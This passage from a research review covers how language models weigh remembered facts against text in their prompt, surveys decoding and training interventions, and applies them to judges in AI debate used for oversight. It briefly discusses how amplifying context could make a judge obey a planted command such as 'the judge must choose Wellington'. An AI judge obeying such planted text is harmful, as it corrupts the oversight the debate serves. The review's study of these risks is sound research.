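| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% |

Switching the layers off reduces the remembered answers, so the layers evidently help to produce them. Training the model gets almost the same result with the layers left on. Switching off ten or more layers sharply reduced the model's use of the document, which suggests that the layers do more than store facts. Even when the model was trained and had layers switched off, about a quarter of its answers matched neither the document nor its memory. Most of the remaining errors were not remembered answers, as in Kortukov and colleagues' experiments with real documents.

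In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. When they prevented the model's representation of a name from drawing on a contradicting passage, the model shifted towards its remembered answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from an ordinary run removed most of that shift. Early attention to the passage therefore seems to suppress the feed-forward layers that would otherwise supply the remembered fact.

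When the prompt contained a picture instead of a name, the model recognised the subject too late for this to happen. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered for a building 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. A debate judge reads names in text, so the mechanism should help it follow what it is shown. The passages in these tests only contradicted the model's memory, but a debate transcript also contains text that supports it, which might weaken the effect.

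### How training data teaches a model which source to trust

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They changed the training documents step by step and tested whether each network followed what it had learned in training or the text in its prompt.

| Training documents | Network's choice when text and memory conflict | Can it use a text about a new person? |
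|---|---|---|
| One paragraph about each person | Memory | No |
| Two differently worded paragraphs about each person | The text, even against well-learned facts | Yes |
| The same, with 1% of the details in the leading paragraphs wrong | The text early in training, memory later | Poorly (31.5% correct) |
| The same, with some people appearing far more often than others | Memory for the most common people, the text for the rarest | Yes (84.0% correct) |

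Repeating a person's details in a second paragraph gives the network practice in copying, because it can predict them from the first. Occasional errors make copying unreliable, so the network does better to rely on its memory once that is good. If everyone appears equally often, though, it seldom needs the text and gradually loses the ability to use it. Including people who appear rarely preserves that ability, because the network remembers them less well and still needs the text. Uneven frequency had little effect without the errors, but too many errors reduced accuracy on new people, which was only 57% when 10% of the details were wrong, even with uneven frequencies.

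These networks only completed short biographies, but Kim and colleagues report similar dynamics in the training of real language models. If they are right, a model learns from ordinary text to rely on memory for a famous subject like Waterloo and on the page for an obscure village. This habit is sensible, because a web page stating that Napoleon won at Waterloo is probably wrong. It causes errors when the question is about a novel, because the correct answer then depends on what is on the page.

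Li and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They show that training a simplified two-layer network to both recall facts and copy from the prompt can put both abilities in the same attention head. When a prompt triggers both, the stronger association determines the answer.

### Adjusting the scores

Context-aware decoding leaves the network unchanged and alters how it chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model once with the text and once without it, then combine the scores that the model would normally convert into probabilities:

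adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the text − a × score without the text

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. At a = 0 the model answers as usual, and Shi and colleagues use a = 1 for knowledge conflicts. Suppose a judge of the Waterloo novel gives these scores:

| Answer | Score with the text | Score without the text | Adjusted score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon (text-correct) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |
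| Wellington (remembered) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.5 |

With the text but no adjustment, Wellington still scores higher than Napoleon, 1.5 to 1.0. After the adjustment, Napoleon scores higher, 3.0 to 0.5. If these are the only two answers, Napoleon's probability is 3% without the text, 38% with it and 92% after the adjustment.

The log-odds model explains why the choice flips. Without the text, Napoleon's log-odds are −1.0 − 2.5 = −3.5. The text adds 3.0, which raises them to −0.5. The method multiplies the text's contribution by 1 + a and leaves the judge's prior unchanged, so with a = 1 the log-odds become −3.5 + 6.0 = 2.5. Any a above about 0.17 would be enough to flip the choice here.

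On passages with swapped names, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained on the original questions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Most of the other models improved on both kinds of passage. When Li and colleagues tried the method on Gemma-2B, however, its score on a set of questions about the history of science fell from 29.9% to 16.9%.

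Where context-aware decoding strengthens the evidence, a newer method can also weaken the prior. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, introduced CK-PLUG, which acts only on words where the text has made the model less certain. It treats that loss of certainty as a sign of conflict and calculates a new score:

new score = m × memory score + (1 − m) × change in score caused by the text

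The scores here are log probabilities. At m = 1 the model answers from memory, at m = 0.5 it ranks the answers as usual, and at m = 0 only the change the text makes to each score counts. In the Waterloo example, the text raised Napoleon's score by 2.0 and lowered Wellington's by 1.0, so at m = 0 Napoleon would lead by 3.0 and have a probability of 95%.

Llama 3 8B normally had a memorization ratio of 43.5% on swapped-name passages. *Parameters vs. Context* reports that changing m could lower the ratio to 9.9% or raise it to 71.9%. The method also has an automatic setting, which chooses m from the model's certainty with and without the text. It had little effect on Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ordinary tasks, which rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on search questions and fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking task.

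CK-PLUG and context-aware decoding can help only when the quotation already has some effect on the judge's output. In the Waterloo example, the surrender scene cuts the judge's confidence in Wellington from 97% to 62%, so CK-PLUG would act. If the confidence stayed at 97%, CK-PLUG would detect no conflict and do nothing. Context-aware decoding would also change nothing, since doubling an effect of zero still gives zero.

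### Training on altered passages

Training can also teach a model to separate what it remembers from what it is shown. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained versions of T5 on questions with four kinds of context: the original passage, a passage with the answer swapped, no passage, and an irrelevant passage. Some models had to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, and to mark the first "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain it.

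A conventionally trained model with 11 billion parameters gave the answer supported by the text for 66.8% of the swapped passages. Adding swapped passages to the training data raised this to 79.6%, and also adding the unanswerable cases raised it to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original passages fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.3%. Models that gave two answers scored almost the same.

The unanswerable cases mattered most for separating the sources. The model's two answers were identical for only 18% of the swapped passages with these cases, compared with 92% without them.

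These are some of the best results for any intervention, but Neeman and colleagues used the same name-swapping procedure to make the training and test passages. The model may have learned to handle that kind of edit and might do worse with a coherent novel. The model also had no opposing argument to read.

### The cost of deferring to the text

None of these methods can distinguish true text from false text. CK-PLUG was tested on passages made false by swapping names. With it, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 63.5% of the time instead of 43.9%, so it repeated false answers from the passages more often. Sun and colleagues warn that making a model rely more on context is harmful when the model should answer from its own knowledge.

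Some models readily follow a false text. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Gemma-2B answered 78% of factual questions correctly with no misleading text and 0.2% after a coherent false paragraph. Instructing it to use only its memory raised accuracy to 10.5%, while JuICE, set to favour memory, raised it to 73.4%. A method that can increase reliance on either memory or the text therefore has an advantage over one that only increases reliance on the text.

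A model that gives more weight to its context may also be more likely to follow commands planted in it, such as "the judge must choose Wellington". Shi and colleagues did not test hostile commands, but in one of their tasks the context was an instruction to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's success rate on this task from 26% to 51%. Following the instruction was correct there, but the formula would amplify a debater's command in the same way.

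Verified quotes reduce these risks in a debate, because a debater can't invent the surrender scene. But the source itself may be false, and the debaters' arguments are also text. Applying context-aware decoding to a whole transcript would amplify its overall effect on the judge, including that of a clever speech for Wellington. A narrower version could compare the transcript with a copy that leaves out the verified quotes, so that only the effect of the quotes is amplified. This would still amplify the English officer's boast along with the surrender.

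### Measures for debate judges

Someone who runs debates may not be able to retrain the judge or alter its network, and adding judges does little if they all remember the same answer. Changing the material or the procedure is more practical. The table lists four such changes and the closest tests of them among the experiments discussed above. Other researchers may have run closer ones.

| Measure | Nearest test | Tested on judges? |
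|---|---|---|
| Replace familiar names | Du and colleagues compared real and invented names in question answering | On graders only in part, since Lee and colleagues varied the fame of names in the reference answers. Not in debates |
| Use unpublished or invented texts | Several groups held debates over little-known stories | Used with debate judges, but without a matching familiar text to measure the benefit |
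| Ask the judge to cite the deciding quote | Sun and colleagues had models copy the sentence that answers a question | Question answering only |
| Flag verdicts that match the no-text answer | Neeman and colleagues had models give a text answer and a memory answer | Question answering only |

Replacing names is the approach best supported by what researchers know about why models resist a text. Jeripity Venkata proposes that this resistance depends on how often the fact appeared in the model's training data and how consistently the sources stated it. An invented battle would not appear in that data. As in the missing experiment, the renaming would have to happen before the debate and extend to every other clue to the battle. The drawback is that a judge that can't recognise the battle also can't detect that a supposed history book has the wrong winner.

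Using unpublished texts avoids the work of renaming and ensures that the judge hasn't read the source in training. The subject also has to be unfamiliar, because a new novel about Waterloo would still conflict with what the judge knows. Unpublished texts suit experiments better than practical oversight, where the people running the debate can't choose which documents matter.

A judge should be able to quote the deciding sentence easily, because conflict barely affected models' ability to find it. But the judge may still not follow that sentence. In the grading experiments, GPT-4o sometimes described the reference accurately and then overrode it. The quote would be more useful as a way for someone else to check the verdict. Experimenters could replace the names in the question and the quote, show both to a second judge, and look for cases where the two judges disagree.

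The value of flagging verdicts that match the no-text answer depends on how often memory and text conflict. The judge from the earlier example is right 97% of the time when memory and text agree and 40% of the time when they conflict. We assume that its no-text answer is always one of the two answers it can choose from.

| Share of questions on which memory and text agree | Verdicts flagged | Flagged verdicts that are wrong | Other verdicts that are wrong |
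|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91% | 10% | 30% |
| 22% | 68% | 69% | 2% |

When agreement is 85%, nearly every verdict is flagged, and the unflagged ones are more likely to be wrong. The flag identifies errors quite well when agreement is 22%, as it was for Mixtral-8x7B on Kortukov and colleagues' news questions. Where agreement is common, experimenters could rerun the flagged debates with the names replaced and investigate only those in which the verdict changes.

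Reading the judge's internal activity might make the flag more precise. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activity of Llama 3 models to detect whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. The classifiers worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. When they were trained on question answering and tested on programming, accuracy stayed close to 50% in most layers, with a peak of 81% in the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier for debate verdicts would therefore probably need training on debates in which the experimenters already knew which source the judge had followed.
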